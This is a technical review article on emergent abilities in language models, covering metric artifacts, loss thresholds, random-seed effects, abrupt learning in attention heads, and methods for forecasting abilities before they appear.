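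On the other three tasks, which were multiple-choice, they compared the probabilities the models gave to the right and wrong options. These probabilities moved together at first as models grew, and accuracy rose substantially only at the scale where they separated. Improvement in the loss before accuracy rises may therefore reflect progress at something other than the task. For example, a model that learns what an answer should look like may give both right and wrong options a higher probability. A continuous metric can show that an ability was growing all along only if it measures how well the model tells right answers from wrong ones.

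Wei and colleagues also tried several of BIG-Bench's partial-credit scores on three tasks with free-form answers, and the jumps remained under every one. This does not rule out the metric explanation, because a partial-credit score does not necessarily rise evenly with the underlying skill. Schaeffer and colleagues show that two of these scores, BLEU and ROUGE, can change sharply themselves. In their simulations, ROUGE, a measure of summary quality, fell steeply when the error rate per token rose from 5% to 10%. BLEU, a similar measure for translations, multiplies together the matches between two texts in runs of one to four words, so a three-word answer identical to the correct one can score zero because it has no four-word run.

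Token edit distance has the opposite weakness, according to Berti and colleagues. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. A model that answers 2724 gets nearly full credit because only one digit is wrong, although the answer is off by 7,000. An answer of 9699 is off by only 25 but has three wrong digits. They conclude that edit distance measures how alike two strings look rather than how well a model can add. This is right if the aim is to judge whether an answer is useful, but 2724 is better evidence of gradual learning than the size of its error suggests, because both digits that needed a carry are correct.

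In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, his reply to the critics, Wei adds that smooth improvement on some tasks does not establish it for all. He gives the example of transcribing words from the phonetic alphabet, where he sees a large kink in the loss itself. He also mentions tasks on which scores fell over several model sizes before rising sharply. The formula $p^L$ produces such a dip only if $p$ itself falls for a while, so all-or-nothing scoring would not be enough to explain it.

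### Errors that are not independent

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors on different tokens are not independent, and this can change the result completely. Suppose a model gets every digit right in half of its five-digit sums and every digit wrong in the other half. The chance that a given digit is right is 0.5, so $p^L$ gives 3% as the share of wholly correct answers, but the true share is 50%. If larger models apply a correct procedure to a growing share of sums, digit accuracy and whole-answer accuracy rise together, and switching from one score to the other would not make the curve smoother.

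Dependence can also make long tasks harder than the formula predicts. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them to keep a running total as new words came in. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, the number of steps a model can complete with probability $s$ is about

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

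A model that is 99% accurate per step should have an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but fewer than half of its runs were still free of mistakes after 15 turns. Sinha and colleagues inserted false totals into the record of earlier turns and showed that a model's own mistakes made further mistakes more likely. Models that reason at length before answering did not have this problem. A single $p$ therefore cannot always describe a model's skill, and the formula gives only a rough picture of how small errors add up.

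### Tasks that need a complete answer

Even a jump that comes entirely from $p^L$ can matter a great deal. In Wei's example, a user who asks for the sum of 15 and 23 wants 38, and 37 is no use. Plotting the results with a different metric doesn't help that user, or a company whose software fails unless every line works. In the table, the chance of a flawless 20-token answer goes from 12% to 54% as $p$ rises from 0.9 to 0.97, which changes what people can do with the model.

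Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares sudden improvement with scale to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height increases steadily with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises from near zero to near certainty over a short period. Many real tasks are a series of such hurdles, and failing to clear one means failing the whole task. People often cannot list the hurdles before they have solved the task, so they may not know which smoothly improving quantity to measure.

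Under Sinha and colleagues' formula, raising the accuracy of each step from 99% to 99.9% extends the length of task a model has an even chance of completing from 69 steps to 693. Almost nobody would notice the difference on a test of single steps. But the tenfold gain in length matters for anyone worried about a model carrying out a long cyberattack, even if the resulting jump is called a product of the metric.

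Wei accepts that a smooth substitute metric would be very valuable if it let people predict the score users care about, but he had not seen substantial evidence that one did. Methods for making such predictions have since become a field of their own, but finding a smooth curve afterwards is much easier than knowing in advance where a useful threshold lies on it.

### What follows from a jump in a score

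In *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, Alpay and Alakkad (2026) generalise Zhao's example of a hidden skill. They prove that a test with a cut-off can jump from fail to pass even if the underlying quantity rises in arbitrarily small steps. In their example, confidence at scale $\lambda$ is $1 - 1/\lambda$ and the cut-off is 0.9. Confidence rises by only about 0.011 between scales 9 and 10, but the result flips at 10. A jump in a threshold metric therefore does not by itself show that anything inside the model, or even its token-by-token accuracy, changed suddenly.

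Whether the underlying quantity was smooth has to be measured for each task, because the theorem does not show it. Alpay and Alakkad gave nine models six problems that each required two correct numbers. Eight models solved none and Qwen3 14B solved all six, a gap they attribute to the scoring. But under their own partial-credit score, the eight weaker models earned at most 1 point out of 6, so that score jumped as well. The models came from five companies and were not a series of increasing size. Gemma 3 27B, which is larger than Qwen3 14B, solved none.

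Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that nothing in their paper implied that language models cannot display emergent abilities, and that only some of the reported ones appeared to be mirages. In an interview with Stanford HAI, Schaeffer went further, saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The evidence supports the paper's more cautious wording. It is strongest for GPT-3's arithmetic and a few LaMDA tasks, but much of the evidence from the BIG-Bench survey is circumstantial, and the team could not query PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla. It also does not cover Du and colleagues' result or a more recent finding about random seeds. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that training runs differing only in their seed can split into successes and failures even under a continuous metric.

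Tests of bias can be distorted in the same ways as tests of skill. Wei and colleagues list five BIG-Bench tasks on which models got worse with size, four of which test social bias. One of the four is a short version of BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal stereotypes. A differently formatted version of BBQ is on their list of tasks on which performance improved smoothly. Someone who ran only one version could have concluded that larger models were more prejudiced or less prejudiced, depending on which version they used.

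## Jumps that remain under continuous measures

Du and colleagues published the first strong evidence that some of the reported jumps remain under a continuous metric, which suggests that scoring rules did not cause all of them.

### Scores plotted against loss

Du and colleagues plotted scores against pretraining loss because training computation, like model size, is a poor measure of how much a model has learned. With the same computation, a developer can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on much more, and the two will end up with different losses.

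The researchers trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each. They saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model at that point in training, about every 43 billion tokens. All three models had the same training text, method of dividing it into tokens and basic design, so their losses were comparable. The researchers tested the checkpoints on 12 datasets, half in English and half in Chinese, which ranged from trivia and reading comprehension to exams and mathematical word problems.

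Checkpoints with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. When the team plotted scores against computation instead, the three models followed different curves on most tasks. On eight of the datasets, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. The exceptions were MMLU, C-Eval (a similar exam in Chinese), GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. The shared threshold is surprising because two of the tests are multiple choice and two require calculating a number. The team also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens each, and none scored clearly above chance on these four tests.

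For MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues then replaced accuracy with two continuous metrics. One was simply the probability the model gave to the right option. The other was the Brier score, which for several options is

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j}\,(y_{ij}-\hat{y}_{ij})^2$$

Here $\hat{y}_{ij}$ is the probability the model gives to option $j$ of question $i$, $y_{ij}$ is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, and $N$ is the number of questions. A lower Brier score is better. A model that ignores the question and always puts all its probability on option A is right a quarter of the time and scores 1.5. A model that also ignores the question but gives each of the four options 25% scores 0.75, which is half as much, although neither model can answer anything. Only a score below 0.75 shows that a model can tell right answers from wrong ones.

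The Brier score improved while the loss was above 2.2, but it got no better than 0.75. Both continuous metrics beat guessing only below the threshold, just as accuracy did. Du and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the LaMDA tasks on which Schaeffer and colleagues had made the jumps disappear. They calculate that only the largest LaMDA model had a better Brier score than random guessing, so the smooth curve shows the smaller models' guesses becoming better calibrated. Their calculation depends on an assumption about how Schaeffer and colleagues scaled the score, which Du and colleagues inferred from the published values.

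Scores climb gradually once the loss is below 2.2, so the curve bends rather than jumps. The long flat stretch before the bend, which all-or-nothing scoring was supposed to explain, remains under the continuous metric. The team did not run the continuous test on the mathematical problems, where early progress could still be going undetected under exact-match scoring. The flat stretch might also occur because small models know some of the answers but have not learned to reply with the letter of an option. But scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar prompt format, rose from the start, and Du and colleagues attribute the difference to difficulty.

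The link between loss and ability can also disappear when the test material differs from the training data, according to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. Du and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and data, so they could not tell whether a second run would have crossed the threshold at the same point.

### Hundreds of runs at the same size

Most studies of scale train one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, a team based at Harvard trained hundreds, changing only the random seed. They used small transformers (the type of network behind most current language models) and two simple tasks to keep the amount of computation manageable.

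In the counting task, the model gets two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and must write every number from the first to the second. Training sequences were up to 30 numbers long, and test sequences were 60 long. In the addition task, the team trained models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. The models wrote their answers last digit first, with hints marking each digit's position. Both tests check whether the model has learned a procedure that works beyond the lengths it has seen. The team varied model size by changing either the number of layers or the width of each layer, and at each size trained 250 models to count and 200 to add.

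At many sizes the results fell into two groups, with some runs solving most of the long problems and others almost none. As size increased, the most common score jumped at a particular size, as in a typical emergence plot. But the average score and the share of runs that scored above 20% rose more gradually.

A made-up example shows how both can happen. Suppose a successful run scores 90 and a failed one scores 10, and the chance of success rises by 20 percentage points with each increase in size. Three laboratories each train one model per size.

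| Size | Chance of success | Average over many runs | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 18 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 30% | 34 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| 3 | 50% | 50 | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| 4 | 70% | 66 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 5 | 90% | 82 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Lab A would report that the ability emerges at size 4, and Lab B at size 3. Lab C would probably suspect a bug. Yet the average score rises by exactly 16 points with each step up in size, so no size is special. If many laboratories did this, about 57% would see one clean jump, though not all at the same size, and about 41% would see the score go up and down. Lab A could find the steady rise by training more models at each size. A better metric would not help, because its model at size 3 can't do the task and its model at size 4 can.

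Using the same seed at every size doesn't help either, because a seed produces unrelated starting weights in networks of different sizes. In the counting experiment, one seed gave a sharp jump and another gave nearly steady improvement.

The team also checked whether exact-match scoring had created the two groups. Their continuous replacement takes the loss on the worst token of each answer and averages it over all the answers:

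$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\ \max_{i}\ \ell_i(x)$$

$X$ is the set of test problems and $\ell_i(x)$ is the loss on token $i$ of the answer to problem $x$. The team used the loss on the worst token because errors are rare and averaging over a whole answer would hide them. The runs still formed two groups under this measure, clearly in addition and less clearly in counting, where the failures were more spread out.

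There was still a real size threshold, but it was lower than a single run would suggest. One-layer networks of any width failed on the longer counting sequences, although they were nearly perfect at the lengths they had trained on. Highly successful runs first appeared at three layers, or at the second-smallest width, and became gradually more common as size increased. The scale-based definition of an emergent ability is therefore hard to apply to single runs, because at many sizes some models have the ability and others do not.

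Changes in the chance of success can even make larger models look worse. As the counting networks got wider, average accuracy fell and then recovered. Successful runs kept improving, but at some widths fewer runs succeeded.

### Multiple-choice questions and grammar

Training a large language model from scratch 80 times would cost far too much, so for MMLU the Harvard team started from two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones, then continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU practice questions. They repeated this with 80 different sets of random weights for each mixture they tried.

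When practice questions made up 5% of the mixture, most versions of the smaller model scored close to zero. This is well below the 25% expected from guessing, so they were not giving valid answers. At 10%, the versions split into two groups, one near zero and the other at 25% or above. Above 20%, all 80 versions scored around 25% or better. Success mostly meant learning to reply in the required form, and only some runs also recovered knowledge of the subjects.

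The two groups remained when the team measured loss instead of accuracy. The team used Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results departs from the closest distribution with a single peak. For the smaller model at 10%, chance would produce a departure as large as the one found less than one time in a thousand (p < 0.001). The training loss of the same runs, by contrast, had a single smooth peak. At 5%, the continuous measure revealed more clustering than accuracy did, because it separated groups of weak models whose accuracies were all near zero.

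With 10% practice questions, the larger model reached about 25% or better in every run. The team attribute this to size, but the larger model also went through its training data five times and the smaller one twice. The number of runs for the larger model is also unclear, because the main text gives 80 per mixture and an appendix gives 20.

A more basic difficulty is that all the versions of a model began with the same pretrained weights except at the top. The experiment shows that relearning the last step can lead to two kinds of outcome, but not that 80 separate pretraining runs would differ in this way. Separate runs might differ more, because chance would affect every layer, or less, because full pretraining has far more data to correct a bad start.

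In its grammar experiment, the team avoided this problem by training the models from scratch. The models had to turn statements into questions. The question form of "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" is "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A cruder rule, which moves whichever auxiliary verb comes first, gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" All the questions in the training data fitted both this rule and the correct one. Other training sentences, which the models only had to copy, had structures that favoured one rule or the other.

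When 90% of those sentences favoured the correct rule, the scores of three-layer networks clustered around 70%. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but a few scored zero because they consistently applied the wrong rule. The six-layer networks again formed two groups when measured by loss. The sentences were artificial and the networks small, but the result matters for hidden flaws because it shows that added capacity can make a network apply a wrong rule more consistently.

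### Abrupt learning within one training run

The seed can also affect when an ability appears during training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia, a set of open models with 154 published checkpoints from each training run. The study covers five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each.

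Baherwani and colleagues' main task prompts the model with a string that ends in 9, followed by the same string without its last token. The model should supply the 9. They counted the task as learned at the first checkpoint where 9 was more probable than any other token. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned it, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though models of the same size learned it at very different points in training.

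Within a run, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. Probability is a continuous metric, but a flat plot of it does not rule out earlier progress. If a model raised the right token's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand, its loss on that token would halve, but the plot would still look flat. For most of training, the checkpoints are also 1,000 steps (weight updates) apart. That is only 0.7% of the run, so the rise is fast, but it could be gradual between checkpoints.

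To find out what had changed inside the model, Baherwani and colleagues looked at attention, the mechanism by which a transformer uses earlier tokens when it processes the current one. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head gives the tokens so far a set of weights, called its attention pattern, which determines how much information it takes from each. The test then went as follows:

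1. They took the first checkpoint that solved the task and the one saved just before it.
2. They ran the prompt through the later checkpoint and recorded the attention pattern of every head.
3. They ran the prompt through the earlier checkpoint with one head's pattern replaced by its later version, and noted how much the probability of the right token rose. They repeated this for each head.
4. They picked the 16 heads with the largest effect and replaced all their patterns at once.

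With the later checkpoint's attention patterns, the earlier checkpoint recovered most of the later one's performance, even though everything else, including the information the heads passed on, still came from the earlier checkpoint. So the earlier checkpoint already had most of what it needed to solve the task, but it did not attend to the right tokens. Two of the heads had previously spread their attention roughly evenly. In the later checkpoint, one attended to the preceding token and the other to the token to be copied, and the task needed both.

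Similar sudden changes appeared in three other tasks: completing a word that had occurred earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people was receiving something. Most models of about 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, never learned the last task.

This is unusually direct evidence, because the researchers changed something inside the model and an ability appeared early. But it has two weaknesses. First, they chose the heads for their effect on a prompt and then measured the combined effect on the same prompt, so some of the improvement may not carry over to other prompts. Second, each "ability" in the main analysis is the ability to complete a single prompt. Baherwani and colleagues analyzed prompts separately because different prompts for the same task became solvable at different times, and averaging would have blurred the jumps.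 A user who wants a model that can repeat any string may therefore see gradual improvement as the model becomes able to repeat more strings.

They partly addressed this by comparing the 16 most important heads for pairs of copying prompts in the 410-million-parameter models. On average, the two lists had six heads in common, compared with the one or two expected by chance. In one of the seven models they examined, only two were the same.

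### Why the right attention pattern is hard to find

Natural text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues also trained small transformers on artificial tasks that have one. In one task, the model was given 16 random bits and had to produce 16 more. Each output bit depended on whether three particular input bits contained an odd number of ones. The loss stayed flat for long periods, then dropped suddenly when the model learned which inputs mattered for another output bit. In the case the team examined closely, two attention heads abruptly focused on those inputs at the same time.

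When the researchers added a bonus to the attention weights on the correct inputs, the model learned smoothly and almost at once. In a second task, the model had to apply a simple local rule to a row of coloured cells, and the flat period grew with the length of the row. With 512 cells, no model made any progress in 10,000 steps. With the bonus, the flat period lasted about 100 steps at every length. This shows that finding the correct attention pattern was the obstacle, at least when that pattern depends on fixed positions. Baherwani and colleagues acknowledge that patterns that depend on the content of the text may behave differently.

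Networks with more heads reached a lower loss on both tasks. The researchers suggest that each head searches separately for a useful pattern, so more heads improve the odds that one will find it. That could explain why the larger Pythia models learned sooner and more reliably, and why chance still played a part.

Induction heads, the copying components linked with in-context learning, are an earlier example. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research into the workings of neural networks, describes how these heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training in one set of models. The models' ability to use earlier text improved sharply over the same period, while the overall loss curve showed only a small bump. When researchers altered the network so that the heads could form more easily, the improvement came earlier, and it appeared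 even in single-layer models, which otherwise never showed it.

A model's behaviour can change suddenly even when its parts change gradually. Barez and colleagues also cite controlled experiments in which many attention heads gradually began to act like induction heads, and their combined effect produced the sharp transition.

### How abrupt learning differs from grokking

Abrupt learning is different from grokking, though people often confuse the two. In grokking, a model memorises its training examples early but starts to answer new ones correctly only much later. This typically requires many passes over a small dataset. In the experiments of *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), each model saw its data only once and did badly on both training and test problems until it suddenly mastered the task, so there was no earlier stage of memorisation. Before the jump, the model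 had gradually been learning useful internal features that did not yet improve its results.

Pretraining can show a delay similar to the one in grokking. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) trained models with 35 to 130 million parameters and tested whether they preferred a grammatical sentence to an almost identical ungrammatical one. They split the test sentences by whether the key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text. On five points of grammar, models reached 80% accuracy on familiar phrases before unfamiliar ones, but on a sixth there was no delay. The researchers had picked grammar tests on which a transition would be measurable, so the results show that the delay occurs but not how common it is.

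### How abrupt gains can add up to a smooth loss curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) offered an explanation in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* for why models' overall loss falls so smoothly if they learn abruptly. They suppose that a model's knowledge consists of many separate skills, called quanta, each of which the model either has or lacks. Some skills are useful far more often than others, and a well-trained model learns the most useful ones first.

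In the simplest version, predicting any given token depends on one skill. The $k$-th most common skill is needed for a fraction $p_k$ of tokens, and this fraction falls as a power of $k$:

$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

On the tokens that need a skill, the loss is $b$ before the model learns it and $a$ afterwards. Once the model has learned the $n$ most common skills, its average loss is

$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k \;\approx\; a + c\,n^{-\alpha}$$

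where $c$ is a constant. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, $n$ grows in proportion to the size of the model, and the part of the loss above $a$ falls as a power of size. This matches the regular curves that researchers observe.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 1. A model with the 10 most common skills lacks the skill needed for 5.8% of tokens, one with the 100 most common for 0.6%, and one with the 1,000 most common for 0.06%. When a model learns the 101st skill, it goes from incapable to fully capable on the tokens that need it. But those tokens make up only about 0.006% of the text, so the loss above $a$ falls by just 1%, which is too small to notice on a graph.

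Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset to check that this can happen. It had 500 subtasks, some far more common than others. Each subtask was to determine whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd number of ones. The overall loss fell smoothly as the networks grew or trained for longer, but on each subtask the networks failed below a certain scale and succeeded above it.

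The fit is less neat for real text, on which Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models of different sizes. Across about 10 million tokens, a few became predictable abruptly at one model size, but most improved at several. The researchers explain this by proposing that most predictions draw on several skills. They concede that smooth learning might be a simpler explanation, and that their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns comes in separate units. They also tried to identify the skills by grouping tokens that would change a small model's weights in similar ways. One group contained tokens that continued a numbered sequence. The sizes of the groups fell off at roughly the predicted rate, with an exponent of −1.24 against an expected −1.08, but the researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more.

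According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the model accurately predicts how loss falls with the number of parameters but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with the number of training steps.

Michaud and colleagues had only one run at each size, so they worried that the sharp improvements on single tokens could be noise from the random seed. Baherwani and colleagues' experiments with ten seeds suggest that this worry was reasonable, but that a jump can depend on the seed and still be real. Learning was abrupt within each run, and its timing varied between runs. Averaging over seeds would produce a smooth curve even though every model had learned suddenly.

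### Whether large models depend as much on luck

The evidence for random success and failure comes from models far smaller than those behind commercial products. Baherwani and colleagues used models with at most 410 million parameters in their Pythia experiments, and they say it is an open question whether the findings extend to larger models and more sophisticated abilities. In most of the experiments, larger models also succeeded more reliably, so an ability that depends on luck at 70 million parameters may be almost certain to appear at 70 billion. Harder abilities could still depend on luck at that size.

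In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) worked at a somewhat larger scale, pretraining OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text. They added entirely new tasks to this text at controlled frequencies. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex.

Their simpler experiments suggest why. Small networks learned a little of a rare task each time it appeared, then lost it while training on common ones. Larger networks had enough capacity for both, so they kept what they had learned until the next example. Huang and colleagues argue that even unlimited training data would not fully make up for a lack of size. On this account, a small model's failure is often not due to an unlucky seed alone, and training it 80 times might still not succeed. This agrees with the results for the one-layer counting networks, none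 of which managed the longer sequences.

Other evidence suggests that the seed matters less for most abilities than the addition and copying experiments imply. A 2025 study by van der Wal and colleagues, reported by Barez and colleagues, compared training runs with different seeds and found that abilities generally appeared at similar stages, although a few runs differed substantially. The Harvard team and Baherwani and colleagues picked tasks known for sudden improvement, so they were likely to find more variation than a broad set of tests would. The unusual runs are still a problem for a developer who can afford to train its largest model only once, because the developer can't tell from a single run whether it is one of them.

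## Predicting an ability before it appears

A developer that can afford only one full-size training run would like to know in advance how the model will perform. It can predict the model's loss fairly well, but predictions of the score on a particular test are much less reliable. There is no established way to foresee an ability that nobody has thought to test for.

### Predicting the loss

To predict a large model's loss, researchers train small models and extend the curve. The usual curve adds a term for the number of training tokens, $D$, to the earlier formula for loss and size:

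$$L(N,D) = L_\infty + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$L_\infty$ is now the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, and $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants.

Earlier surveys found such curves unreliable when they were fitted to models with 100 million parameters or fewer. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, traced the problem to poor tuning. Before training, developers choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. The team fitted curves to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the curves on models with up to 268 million. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they got no usable curve. With 64 combinations the curve was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

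Small models need more tries because fewer settings work well for them. Of the randomly chosen combinations of settings, 7.9% brought a 4-million-parameter model close to its best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% for a 134-million-parameter model. Four random combinations therefore have a 28% chance of including a good one for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger. A researcher who stops at four will usually underrate the small models, and the curve will have the wrong slope.

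Even a careful fit becomes unreliable far from the data, because results from small models do little to pin down $L_\infty$. Suppose two fits give losses of $1.5 + 2.0\,n^{-0.3}$ and $1.8 + 1.7\,n^{-0.381}$, where $n$ is the model's size in multiples of 4 million parameters. Between 4 and 34 million parameters, the two agree to within about 0.02. At 40 billion, the first predicts 1.63 and the second 1.85. When Lourie and colleagues repeated their own fits on different samples of runs, the curves diverged in this way. They recommend using small experiments to choose between model designs, but not to predict the final loss of a much larger model.

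### From loss to a test score

The two-step method predicts a large model's loss from its training computation, then converts the loss into a score. For the conversion, researchers plot smaller models' scores against their losses and fit a curve such as

$$y = a\,e^{cx} + b$$

where $y$ is the score and $x$ is the model's error in predicting a held-out text. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* reports that one version, called FLP, predicted the scores of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters with relative errors of about 5% and 10%. The conversion needs some models that already beat guessing.

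In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked how often scores follow such a curve. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores got worse as the models improved, changed direction, jumped, scattered widely or showed no trend.

The 39% applies to one set of models and tests, and whether a task looks regular can vary between studies. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group of models showed no trend because their losses were too similar, but a trend appeared in another study whose models covered a wider range. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another that offered more answer choices.

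The choice of text used to measure loss can even reverse a conclusion about which training data gives better results. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama, on a test of conversational questions. At a given loss, the RedPajama models did better than the C4 models when the loss was measured on C4, but worse when it was measured on computer code. The researchers stress that they are describing current practice, and that better methods may make scores easier to predict.

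One way to predict an ability before it appears is to measure very low success rates in small models. PassUntil, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2023, has a model attempt a problem repeatedly until it succeeds. A small model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts scores zero on most tests, but PassUntil can measure its success rate and add a usable point to a curve of success rate against model size. Hu and colleagues tried this only on models of up to 2.4 billion parameters. The method also helps little with multiple-choice questions, where a model that knows nothing succeeds about once in four attempts by guessing.

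### Why wrong answers make multiple-choice scores unpredictable

A multiple-choice score depends on the wrong options as well as the right one. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces how the score is calculated. The calculation begins with the probability the model gives to the right answer out of everything it could write next. The scorer then discards everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. The answer counts as correct if the right option has the highest probability.

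Here is a made-up question with four options, answered by three models of increasing size.

| Model | Right option | Tempting wrong option | Other two together | Right option's share of the four | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 50% | Correct |
| Medium | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 40% | Wrong |
| Large | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 67% | Correct |

The probability of the right option rises with each increase in model size, but the medium model gets the question wrong because the probability of a plausible wrong option rises faster for a while. A forecaster would have to predict both probabilities to predict the result.

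Schaeffer and colleagues tested five model families on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between the models' scores and the computation used to train them within each family. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log probability of the right answer had a correlation with computation above 0.75 on about 90% of questions. Rescaling that probability to the listed options reduced the share to 40%, and scoring answers as right or wrong reduced it further. The Brier score, which the 2023 paper on the "mirage" had used to smooth out jumps, did not restore the correlation, so a score can improve smoothly and still be hard to predict.

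A low correlation on single questions overstates the difficulty somewhat. If every model in a family gets an easy question right, the score doesn't correlate with computation but is still easy to predict. Averaging over many questions removes some noise, but Schaeffer and colleagues argue that it doesn't remove the noise caused by changes in the probabilities of wrong options. Extra probability on a wrong option changes the result only if that option overtakes the right one, so gains and losses don't simply cancel out. They suggest fitting a separate curve to each wrong option of each question. It is unclear whether this would work, because models that give the right answer the same probability can give the wrong ones probabilities that differ by several orders of magnitude.

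An average score can also stay flat while its parts change. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* reports that Wu and Lo (2024) sorted test questions by difficulty and found that, as models grew, they first got worse on hard questions while improving on easy ones. The two trends cancelled out until both turned upwards. Fitting separate curves to the easy and hard questions predicted the later rise better than fitting one curve to the average. But Wu and Lo used existing results to identify the hard questions, and a forecaster facing a new test may not have such results.

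### Fine-tuning small models to reveal an ability early

If every existing model scores at chance when prompted, a developer can try fine-tuning them on the task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuned models begin to beat chance at a higher loss, meaning at an earlier stage of pretraining or a smaller size. The more examples they used for fine-tuning, the earlier the ability appeared. They modelled the score as

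$$\text{score} = s\,\max\big(E(F) - L,\ 0\big) + s_0, \qquad E(F) = k(\log F)^{\gamma} + C$$

Here $L$ is the pretraining loss, $F$ is the number of fine-tuning examples and $s_0$ is the score from guessing. $E(F)$ is the loss below which the ability appears, and $s$, $k$, $\gamma$ and $C$ are fitted constants. To predict when the ability will appear without fine-tuning, they set $F$ to the small number of examples that fit in a prompt.

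Suppose the ability appears at a loss of 2.1 after fine-tuning on 6,400 examples, at 2.0 with 800 and at 1.9 with 100. Each eightfold cut in examples lowers the threshold by 0.1. With five examples in a prompt and no fine-tuning, the ability should then appear at a loss of about 1.76, which none of the models has reached yet.

The team tested this on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They used checkpoints of the smallest model to predict the loss at which the ability would appear in the larger ones, on four tests: MMLU, the GSM8K word problems, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, which asks whether sentences are grammatical. All four predictions were within 0.1 of the true loss. They then repeated the forecast with less-trained checkpoints to see how early they could have made it. On MMLU, the first model to show the ability had used 4.3 times as much computation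 as the most advanced checkpoint needed for the forecast. The ratio was 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on CoLA and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA.

This is useful, but it doesn't work very far ahead. An error of 0.1 in the loss can also mean a large error in model size. The team also fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 2 models on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The 70-billion-parameter version solved only 0.16% of them when prompted. They predicted that the ability would appear when the loss fell by another 0.15, which they estimated would take about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check the prediction without a larger model trained on the same data.

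Snell and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning reveals an ability the model already has or helps it learn one sooner. The distinction may not matter much to someone worried about misuse. The smallest fine-tuning sets that worked often had only a few hundred examples, so a developer who tests a model only by prompting can miss an ability that a user could bring out with a little fine-tuning.

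### How much of emergence is in-context learning

An ability can also stay hidden because the prompt contains no examples. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes how Lu and colleagues tested four model families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) on 22 tasks. Without examples, the models did only slightly better than guessing on all but two tasks. One exception, on Hindu mythology, depended on memory, and the other tested the grammar of nonsense words. Lu and colleagues concluded that the apparent emergence of reasoning was mostly in-context learning. They also concluded that instruction tuning, which trains a model on tasks phrased as requests, improved results without adding genuine reasoning.

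The survey objects that later models are far more capable, citing OpenAI's o3, which scored 87.7% on PhD-level science questions. The old models are therefore a poor guide to what current ones can do. But a high score doesn't show where the newer models' ability comes from, because very good in-context learning could also produce it.

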